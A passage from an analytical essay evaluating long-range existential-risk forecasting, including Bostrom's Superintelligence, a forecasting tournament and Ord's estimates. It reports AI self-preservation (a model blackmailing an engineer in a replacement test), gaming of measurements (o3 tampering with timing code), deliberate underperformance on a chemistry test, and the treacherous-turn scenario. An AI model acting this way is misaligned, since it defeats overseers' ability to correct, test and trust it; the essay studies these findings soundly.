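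The usual reply to Popper is that macrostrategists can work with conditional claims, bounds and rough probabilities instead of detailed prophecies. Bostrom argues that predictability is a matter of degree, and that ruling out even one scenario is a modest kind of prediction. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had argued that societies can prepare for the future without accurate prediction if they learn from experience and have healthy institutions. Bostrom replies that this approach still relies on predictions that past lessons will continue to apply and that a given institution will adapt well.

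This is right but incomplete, because the three alternatives to prophecy are not equally safe. A conditional claim survives Popper's argument if no new knowledge could break the link between the condition and the result. "If carbon dioxide doubles, the planet will warm" does fairly well. "If anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass and a battery, cities will be ruined" does worse, because somebody might invent a defence. A bound survives if no new knowledge could push the quantity past it.

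Rough probabilities are the most vulnerable to the objection that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. A forecaster can say that a discovery has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2100, but if the objection is right, it is unclear where the 20 per cent comes from. Bostrom points out that a traveller's position after one hour may be unpredictable even though she will predictably have arrived after five. We can predict her arrival if other people have made the same journey, but nobody has seen a technological civilisation reach a final state, or knows that there is one.

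Max Daniel, a researcher at FHI, replied instead that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". In Masrani's summary, Daniel argues that both problems involve social, economic and technological developments that are unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore the climate. Forecasters combine laws and trends in both cases. For example, if computing keeps getting cheaper at the present rate, they can work out when computing power equal to a human brain's will cost a given sum.

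Masrani answers that the two kinds of forecast differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on physical laws while AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation, for example, implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Extrapolating a trend can mislead, as it would if someone used a small child's growth rate to predict adult height.

Physics can be used to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4°C. How much carbon dioxide people will emit depends on politics, prices and inventions, and can't be calculated from a physical law. So Daniel is right about emissions, and Masrani is right that AI forecasters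 have nothing as solid as the greenhouse effect. But Masrani weakens the contrast between climate and AI forecasts by dismissing many climate predictions 80 or 100 years ahead as practically meaningless. He accepts only modest findings, such as that more greenhouse gas means more warming. If those can justify a climate policy, modest findings about AI might justify an AI policy.

The claim that trends stop is also a poor guide to when they will stop. In 2021, Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Four years later, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins reported that a rapidly growing number of research leaders thought AGI feasible within decades or even years.

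### Whether science could detect a danger from AI

Better facts about today's AI might not settle the dispute over extinction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI, and found that 82 per cent of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but seldom over present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts,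 but the question of recovery would be hard for anyone to settle, because the obvious test requires a failure to happen.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether theory could take the place of such an experiment. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They consider what they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They state this hypothesis informally and take no position on whether it is true.

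They set out a typical argument for it. People cannot specify exactly what they value, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take apart the world that humans need to live, since almost anything can be used as a resource. Restrictions would not contain a powerful enough AI, because it could act through people, copy itself, remove the restrictions or do something its designers had not foreseen.

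A model that could test this argument does not have to be accurate in every respect, but it has to include whatever the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues compare a dispute over whether a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A diagram with a stationary Moon is useless for settling it, however good the rest of the diagram is. They apply the same reasoning to AI and arrive at these conditions:

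| What the model needs | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Somebody designed or chose it as a reasonably accurate picture of the problem | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |
| The things people care about are not basic building blocks | A game with one button for "help" and another for "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
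| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a part of the universe without people |
| The AI has at least one of the four ways round restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside *Minecraft* |

A rigorous proof also requires that outstanding experts be able to work out nearly the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets all of them may be too complicated for proofs. Experiments could replace proofs, but the informative ones might require building ever more powerful AI, which may itself be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect a real risk of extinction.

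This result helps both sides less than it might seem to. It is a reply to sceptics who say that a real danger would have shown up in a model or an experiment by now, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is real, since a nonexistent risk would not show up either. It also means that pessimists cannot claim to have demonstrated their case scientifically. The pessimistic reading of the result is itself uncertain, because Kovarik and colleagues say only that a manageable model may be impossible and do not prove it.

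The hypothesis is also hard to refute, much as the completion conjecture is because it sets no date. If a very powerful AI turned out to be harmless, a defender could say that it had not pursued its goal to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish their version from a quantitative one, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause disaster. Only the quantitative version would be useful to a government, and it would be much easier to refute.

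Parts of the argument are already testable. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an AI found that it could do well by going round in circles, which its designers had not intended. This is evidence that people specify goals badly, but not that bad specifications are fatal. Kovarik and colleagues themselves suggest splitting the question into smaller ones that researchers could answer using manageable models. AI companies are building more powerful systems, so they will produce some of the experimental evidence whether or not anyone thinks it wise to collect it.

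### A limit on natural extinction

Some very general claims about humanity's future are supported by evidence. The best example is the upper bound on the risk of natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and, by a less demanding standard, probably below 1 in 87,000.

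They also apply the less demanding standard to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, and get a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000. That figure is less secure as a limit for a single species, because a genus can outlast some of its species, and *Homo* has lost several.

Unlike the completion conjecture, the bound could have failed a test. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reasoned that if it was sound, similar species should not die out much faster than it allows, and natural catastrophes capable of killing everyone should not happen more often. The rates they cite fit both predictions. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives 18 in 541 million years.

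Volcanoes were a difficult case for Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years. The researchers treat this rate as above their highest ceiling on the annual risk of extinction, 1 in 14,000, although it is slightly below that and well above their lower ceiling of 1 in 87,000. They reply that such eruptions need not cause extinction. Toba, the largest of the past two million years, erupted about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. This reply depends on archaeological evidence that could have contradicted it, whereas a defender of the completion conjecture can explain away a missing technology without any evidence.

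Popper's argument does not undermine the bound either. The bound concerns dangers that people faced for 200,000 years with very little science, and new knowledge would mostly help them to survive such dangers. The more serious objection is that people today may be vulnerable in ways their ancestors were not. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how the old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. For nearly all of the period on which the bound is based, people lived by hunting and gathering and did not depend on power grids or harvests.

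Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this. They restrict the bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and mention that a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. They add that the bound remains informative. Modern conditions would have to make a natural disease between 14 and 870 times more dangerous for it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, so most of that risk would be man-made. This is a fair point about how to classify the risk, but calling a pandemic spread by air travel man-made does not make it less deadly. Baum's objection is probably stronger for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction, because the world's 8 billion people are spread across every continent and a disaster that ruined the cities could still leave millions alive.

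The bound is well supported partly because it excludes man-made risks, which macrostrategists worry about most. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the evidence on those risks involves far more speculation. Their main illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000. But the one in a thousand is only an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. If the figure were one in ten thousand, the risk would be 1 in 30,000, which is below the bound.

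### Becker's attack and Ćirković's answer

The science journalist Adam Becker attacked much of this thinking in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligent AI and settlements in space. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), an essay posted to the PhilSci Archive, an online repository for the philosophy of science. Ćirković accuses Becker of calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. The essay is openly hostile and discusses Becker's politics at length, though they have no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible.

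The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. It would be odd to regulate AI companies for fear that they will succeed at something impossible, but people can do harm by attempting the impossible. Some alchemists, for example, poisoned themselves with mercury while trying to make gold.

Ćirković also quotes a 2018 essay in which Becker warned that a crude demand for falsifiability "will hold science back". Becker's example was the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who proposed the neutrino in 1930 despite his own misgivings. Ćirković thinks this tolerance of bold ideas should extend to settling Mars. But Pauli proposed a particle with definite properties, and experimenters detected it in 1956. Physicists lost very little by waiting for evidence. A government that spends heavily on a Mars colony, or rearranges its laws around superintelligence, has to decide before the evidence is available.

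Their dispute over Mars also involves a prediction with no deadline. Becker argues that even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were on its way, people would do better to stay on Earth than to move to the kind of Mars base Elon Musk wants to build. Everyone on Earth would probably die, he writes, but everyone on Mars definitely would once supplies stopped. Ćirković replies that settlers would need supplies only at first and would almost certainly become independent at some point. No failed colony could refute that, because the next one might succeed. Becker's view that people are not leaving Earth is much easier to refute, because a single self-sufficient settlement would be enough.

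Becker's claim is better by Popper's standard because it is easier to refute, but that does not make it likely to be true. Whether he is right depends partly on questions researchers can study now, such as how much radiation settlers would receive and whether mammals can reproduce normally in Martian gravity.

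## How earlier conjectures have fared

Some of macrostrategy's conjectures about AI are now old enough to compare with events, but a claim is hard to score if it has no date, as with the completion conjecture, or if its wording is vague. A forecaster who writes that something "might" happen is not wrong if it doesn't. Admirers and critics also tend to pick their examples afterwards. Remembering only a futurist's best guesses makes the futurist seem more accurate than they were, so a fair assessment has to include all the guesses, even the forgotten ones.

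Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presents all of these difficulties. In the preface, he says that many of the book's points are probably wrong. He lists his hedging words, from "possibly" to "almost certainly", and says that he placed each one deliberately. He adds that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. This is honest, but it makes it hard to count any single error against him. Most of the book also concerns superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, which nobody has built yet.

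### Six claims from *Superintelligence*

Six of the book's claims are firm enough to score, at least roughly.

| Subject | What Bostrom wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | AI will probably "be first to cross the finishing line" | Right so far, but not for his reason |
| Language | An AI with adult-level language would be at most "a very short step" from general ability | Undecided, leaning towards mistaken |
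| Speed | A takeoff "will likely be explosive" | Undecided |
| Goals | A definition of happiness must use terms that "appear in the AI's programming language" | Mistaken about the obstacle, right that goals misfire |
| Instrumental goals | Some are "likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent" | Right about some behaviour in tests, undecided about "almost any" |
| Concealment | An AI may "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests" | Right |

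In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a copy of it as software), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought AI would probably arrive first and would need the capacity to learn at the core of its design. Both judgements look good. But he expected AI to beat emulation because engineers could borrow from partial emulations of the brain, and large language models did not come from scanning brains. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) points out that the book could not cover the architecture behind ChatGPT, which researchers first published in 2017.

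Bostrom's adjustment to other people's dates has done less well. The experts in the surveys he reported gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. He thought this left too little probability for later dates. Nobody can score a forecast for 2075 yet, but AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against moving the dates later.

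A blogger's *Book Review* (April 2026) calls the claim about language a little inaccurate, because computers could by then mostly interpret natural language but had not reached general intelligence. By the end of 2022, chatbots could converse fluently but plainly could not do most people's jobs. A defender can answer that those chatbots did not understand language as well as an adult, or that general ability was still only a short step away. Bostrom does not say how long a very short step is. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, some six years after ChatGPT, a historian might call that short, but it would be a long time by the standards of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff.

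Takeoff is the period that begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult's general ability and ends when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom calls it fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff the least likely. His argument starts from a simple equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

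Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An AI that can do AI research adds its own effort to that of its designers. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, the designers' constant effort *c* doubles the system's ability *I* every 18 months, so that d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. At the crossover point, the system contributes as much effort as its designers, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Ability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, although Bostrom notes that physical limits would prevent this.

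The explosion in this illustration depends on his assumption that recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so that a system twice as able is twice as easy to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and the system improves at a steady rate. The mathematics doesn't establish which of these assumptions is realistic.

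Reviewers saw this gap early. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collects several doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stall progress in AI. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its development.

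There is now some evidence of AI improving AI. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up part of Gemini's training and so cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The feedback loop is therefore real, though a 1 per cent saving is far from the crossover point. AI's share of the work at AI companies has grown since, but this does not necessarily mean faster progress, because companies are also buying far more computing power and people may remain the bottleneck in the remaining work. To settle the question, researchers would have to separate these effects and measure whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

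One part of the case for a fast takeoff has already weakened. Bostrom thought a machine might reach human level and then improve rapidly by reading the Internet. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, found the case for a faster takeoff weak, partly because reserves like the Internet's content can be used only once and probably already had been. Developers did use this reserve early, since they needed much of the public web to train language models. Bostrom had also said that takeoff might be slow if the first human-level system came from a large project with expensive supercomputers that nobody could cheaply multiply, which describes today's AI companies fairly well.

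Bostrom's account of how people would give an AI its goals has held up worst. He imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to define it in code, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. He concluded that writing out human values in this way was hopeless, and nobody has managed it. He also feared that an AI might be unable to represent any human value while it was unintelligent, and might resist having its goals changed once it was superintelligent. Language models have largely removed the first problem. They learn a usable concept of happiness from text long before they are superintelligent, and developers then shape their behaviour with human ratings and instructions written in ordinary English.

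Bostrom also discussed AI that learns values. He imagined an agent told to carry out whatever values a sealed letter describes. The agent could make sensible guesses about them from other things people have written. But he insisted that an AI might understand what people meant and still not care. For example, in a June 2025 test, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make programs run faster, sometimes tampered with the code that measured their speed. When METR described this kind of cheating to the model and asked whether the user wanted it, the model answered no all ten times. So engineers have made much more progress on getting a machine to represent human wishes than on getting it to act on them reliably.

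Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. His examples are preserving themselves, keeping their present goals, and gaining greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then make fewer of them.

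The most striking evidence on self-preservation comes from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the report on capabilities and safety tests published with the model in May 2025. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI and was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario to leave the model few options, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84 per cent of trials even when the emails said that the replacement shared the model's values.

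This looks like a success for Bostrom, but models sometimes resorted to blackmail even when the replacement shared their values, which fits his theory poorly. On his account, most agents want to survive in order to achieve their goals, and an AI might be indifferent to its own end if a successor would pursue the same aims. A model that resorts to blackmail anyway may be imitating the many people and fictional robots in its training data who try to stay alive. It may even have learned the pattern from discussions of *Superintelligence*. The blackmail was more frequent when the replacement did not share the model's values, which suggests that the motive Bostrom describes also plays some part. But all the leading language models learn from similar text, so tests on them are weak evidence about "almost any" intelligent agent.

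Bostrom argued that testing an AI in a controlled environment could not prove it safe, because friendly and unfriendly systems would both have reason to behave well there. An unfriendly one might also fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research described a test in which o3 came across a document saying that a model would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent in chemistry. The model reasoned in writing that it should get some answers wrong, and then did so.

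OpenAI and Apollo trained the model to stop acting covertly, and the rate of covert behaviour across their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's output also referred more often to being tested, and awareness of the tests may explain part of the fall. As Bostrom described, researchers cannot easily tell whether a model has improved or has only learned to behave well when tested.

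Bostrom's larger claim is about what he calls the treacherous turn, in which a weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. In his story, people trust it because years of experience have taught them that smarter AI is safer, "a lesson based on science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing". Nobody can observe the turn itself until an AI is strong enough to defeat human opposition. So far, though, developers have had a warning that the people in his story never got, because testers caught deception while the systems were still weak, and o3 wrote its plan where they could read it. Bostrom would reply that a more capable system would hide its reasoning as well.

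### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Scoring the predictions in a single book depends heavily on the scorer's judgment. A tournament is a better test because the organisers fix the questions and collect the probabilities in advance. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the institute says it wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions is associated with particular views about the long term.

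The 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting on many subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

Months of argument, with money at stake, hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

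The institute later recruited 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. Neither side changed its estimate much during the project. Like the podcast guests whom Koçak and her colleagues studied, they seem to disagree less about what will happen in the next few years than about how to reason from that to the rest of the century.

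### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute published its scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on standard tests. Three of these tests were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

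| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same advances in language models raised all four results, so it is fairer to treat them as closer to one surprise than four. On a simple average, the experts' probabilities were about two and a half times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities together would make the full set of outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures, but that assumes the four outcomes were independent.

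The experts' success on AI may also be partly due to a habit of expecting their own fields to advance quickly. The same habit would help explain why they did worse than the superforecasters on the tournament's green technology questions, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

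Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants could not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue. Even the median of everyone's forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Masrani is right that trends stop, but over three years the assumption that they would continue was hard to beat.

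### From three years to 2100

The most accurate participants disagreed about extinction, so they had no shared estimate for everyone else to adopt. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on each of the long-term risks.

This is weak evidence that no such link exists. There were only thirty-eight questions, and most had nothing to do with AI. The participants were also a select group of fairly similar ability, which makes it hard to detect any effect of ability on their opinions. For much the same reason, a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and points scored.

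The larger difficulty is that the questions require different knowledge. Someone who correctly predicts an AI's score in a mathematics competition has shown some understanding of how fast the technology is improving. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires judging what goals such systems will have, whether people can control them, and how governments will respond. A superforecaster could be badly wrong about the Olympiad and right about all of these. The misses do matter for anyone who gave a low estimate because they thought powerful AI was a long way off. They have lost one reason for optimism and should probably raise their estimate, though the scores don't show by how much.

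Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent probability that AI would cause human extinction by then, and the median expert gave 3 per cent. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but no one would be alive to compare the forecasts. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that would barely favour the superforecasters, because the 99.62 per cent probability they gave this outcome is only about 1.03 times the experts' 97 per cent.

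More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 1 per cent and the experts 9 per cent. Eight-year forecasts are a more useful test than three-year ones, though eight years is still much shorter than the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

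### Older forecasts with longer horizons

Researchers can also check how forecasts made decades ago turned out. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to do this for forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the outcomes of some precise ones were hard to find out. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a reader could not tell whether a correct one had been difficult or easy to make. It was often unclear whether the forecasters had a strong incentive to be accurate, and very few studies could show which methods had helped.

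Muehlhauser also complained that most arguments on the subject, for and against, rest on a few examples of forecasts that came true or didn't. His employer, Open Philanthropy, planned to keep attaching probabilities to long-range forecasts about its own grants, so that it might eventually have better evidence. Macrostrategists could do the same. A claim such as "takeoff will likely be explosive" would be much more useful to later readers if it came with a probability, a definition and a date.

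In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, used the book as a first case in his investigation. Richard Albright had already asked a panel to judge the list in 2002, and the panel decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, a poor result for events considered very likely. In computing and communications, however, about 80 per cent had arrived. Albright thought that steady trends in the underlying technology had made these fields easier to predict. His explanation gives some support to forecasting AI capabilities from trends in computing, but none to forecasting AI's effects on society.

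Later reviewers disagree about how accurate futurists have been in general. Karnofsky's 2022 essay "The track record of futurists seems … fine" relied on a study of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. That same year, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by a different group of well-known futurists and found that most of them were wrong far more often than right. Luu also thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous. Muehlhauser's complaint about vagueness would lead one to expect such disagreement over scoring.

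### Noticing a problem and explaining it

Bostrom and FHI can more credibly claim to have noticed an important subject early. Sandberg says the institute usually found a neglected topic, showed that people could make progress on it, helped a field to form, and then moved on. In 2009, Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI grew too long and became *Superintelligence*, several years before most governments took an interest in the subject.

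Bostrom wrote that *Superintelligence* was likely to be seriously wrong and misleading, but that the alternatives were worse, including the "null hypothesis" that people could safely ignore superintelligence for the time being. Brundage thought in 2015 that the book had demolished this null hypothesis but had hardly settled how fast a takeoff would be. His judgement still looks right. AI companies now routinely test their models for deception before releasing them, and few people, if any, would argue that they should stop because the subject is not worth studying.

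The rule against counting only the hits applies here too. By 2010 FHI's researchers had decided that human enhancement, their first main subject, would probably have little impact in the near future compared with AI and global catastrophes. They also worked extensively on whole brain emulation, which AI has overtaken. Sandberg reports that many of the ideas from FHI's 2007 workshop on emulation had become practical by 2023, but emulation has had far less effect on the world than AI. Having one of several chosen subjects prove very important is a good result, though less impressive than it looks to someone who has heard only about AI.

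Noticing a subject early also takes a different skill from explaining how it works. Bostrom used the same kind of reasoning to conclude that AI might deceive its testers, which was right, and that the difficulty of representing human values would be a major obstacle for its designers, which was wrong. Readers in 2014 had no reliable way to tell which conclusion would hold up. They learned that later from engineers who built the systems and from testers who knew what to look for partly because Bostrom had described it.

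## Probabilities without data and very large stakes

Some probabilities describe how often something happens. Anyone who doubts that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four can roll it a thousand times and count. Subjective probabilities describe how strongly a person believes something, so they make sense even for an event that can happen only once. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to one, and people must revise them by Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence should move a belief. Two people can follow these rules and still disagree because they started with different probabilities.

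With plenty of evidence, people's initial probabilities soon stop mattering. A forecaster who makes many similar forecasts is also easy to check. If she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction in this way, and people who start with very different estimates have little evidence that would lead them to agree.

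### Toby Ord's one in six

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *The Precipice*, where Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, went through the figures with him. They include these:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
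|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total, including other risks | 1 in 6 |

The evidence for Ord's risk estimates varies widely. Astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and have plotted their paths. For AI, Ord gives about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent, but neither number comes from counting anything. AI and engineered pandemics make up about four-fifths of his estimate of total risk, so that estimate depends mostly on guesses.

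Ord thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about existential risks and describe their likelihood only in words. A "serious" risk might mean one in a million, which can be enough to justify wearing a seat belt, or something far higher. He does not expect his evidence to compel anyone to accept his numbers. *The Precipice* warns readers not to treat them as completely objective or precise, since they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes this warning and adds that people might still anchor on the numbers too strongly.

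In estimating one in six, Ord also assumes that people will respond to the dangers. If they mostly kept ignoring them, he would put the risk at one in three. He prefers the lower figure as his headline because "business as usual" is hard to define. But neither figure measures how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it.

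Critics often accuse such tables of false precision. Cremer and Kemp ask how researchers can compare risks with "different quantities of evidence and degrees of plausibility", and they complain that the field's dominant approach neglects what other fields have learned about assessing risk. Ord's table is open to the charge of false precision because it gives the asteroid and AI figures in the same form, so a reader who sees only the table could easily think that someone had measured both.

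Ord's caveats answer part of the complaint, but his order of magnitude is also in dispute. He says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means roughly 3 to 30 per cent. The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 0.38 per cent, though that figure covers only extinction. Ord's reply to such disagreement is that someone who put the risk from AI at one in a hundred should still treat it as a global priority. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not help a government decide how much to give up to avoid it.

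Ord does revise his views when the evidence changes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave almost four years after *The Precipice* came out, he said that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, partly because scientists had ruled out some of the more extreme responses to carbon dioxide. He thought that nuclear risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. He also said that the book's AI scenario, about agents that pursue goals, did not directly apply to language models, though people would probably be able to build agents from them, which AI companies have since done. Readers can judge whether each of these developments should raise or lower the risk, but it is much harder to judge by how much.

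### Other ways of getting a number

Ord's method is common in the field. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources covering 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45 per cent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or analytical arguments. The table gives some of their informal ratings of the methods.

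| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low |

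The doomsday argument is the best-known purely analytical argument. Its premise is that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, and its conclusion is that humanity probably does not have a vastly longer future ahead. Philosophers have used versions of it to support very different estimates, including a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century and a less than 2.5 per cent chance within 5,100 years.

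Having data does not guarantee agreement either. Some virologists make influenza viruses more dangerous to study them, and two groups of scientists estimated the risk that this work would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then spreads outside, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

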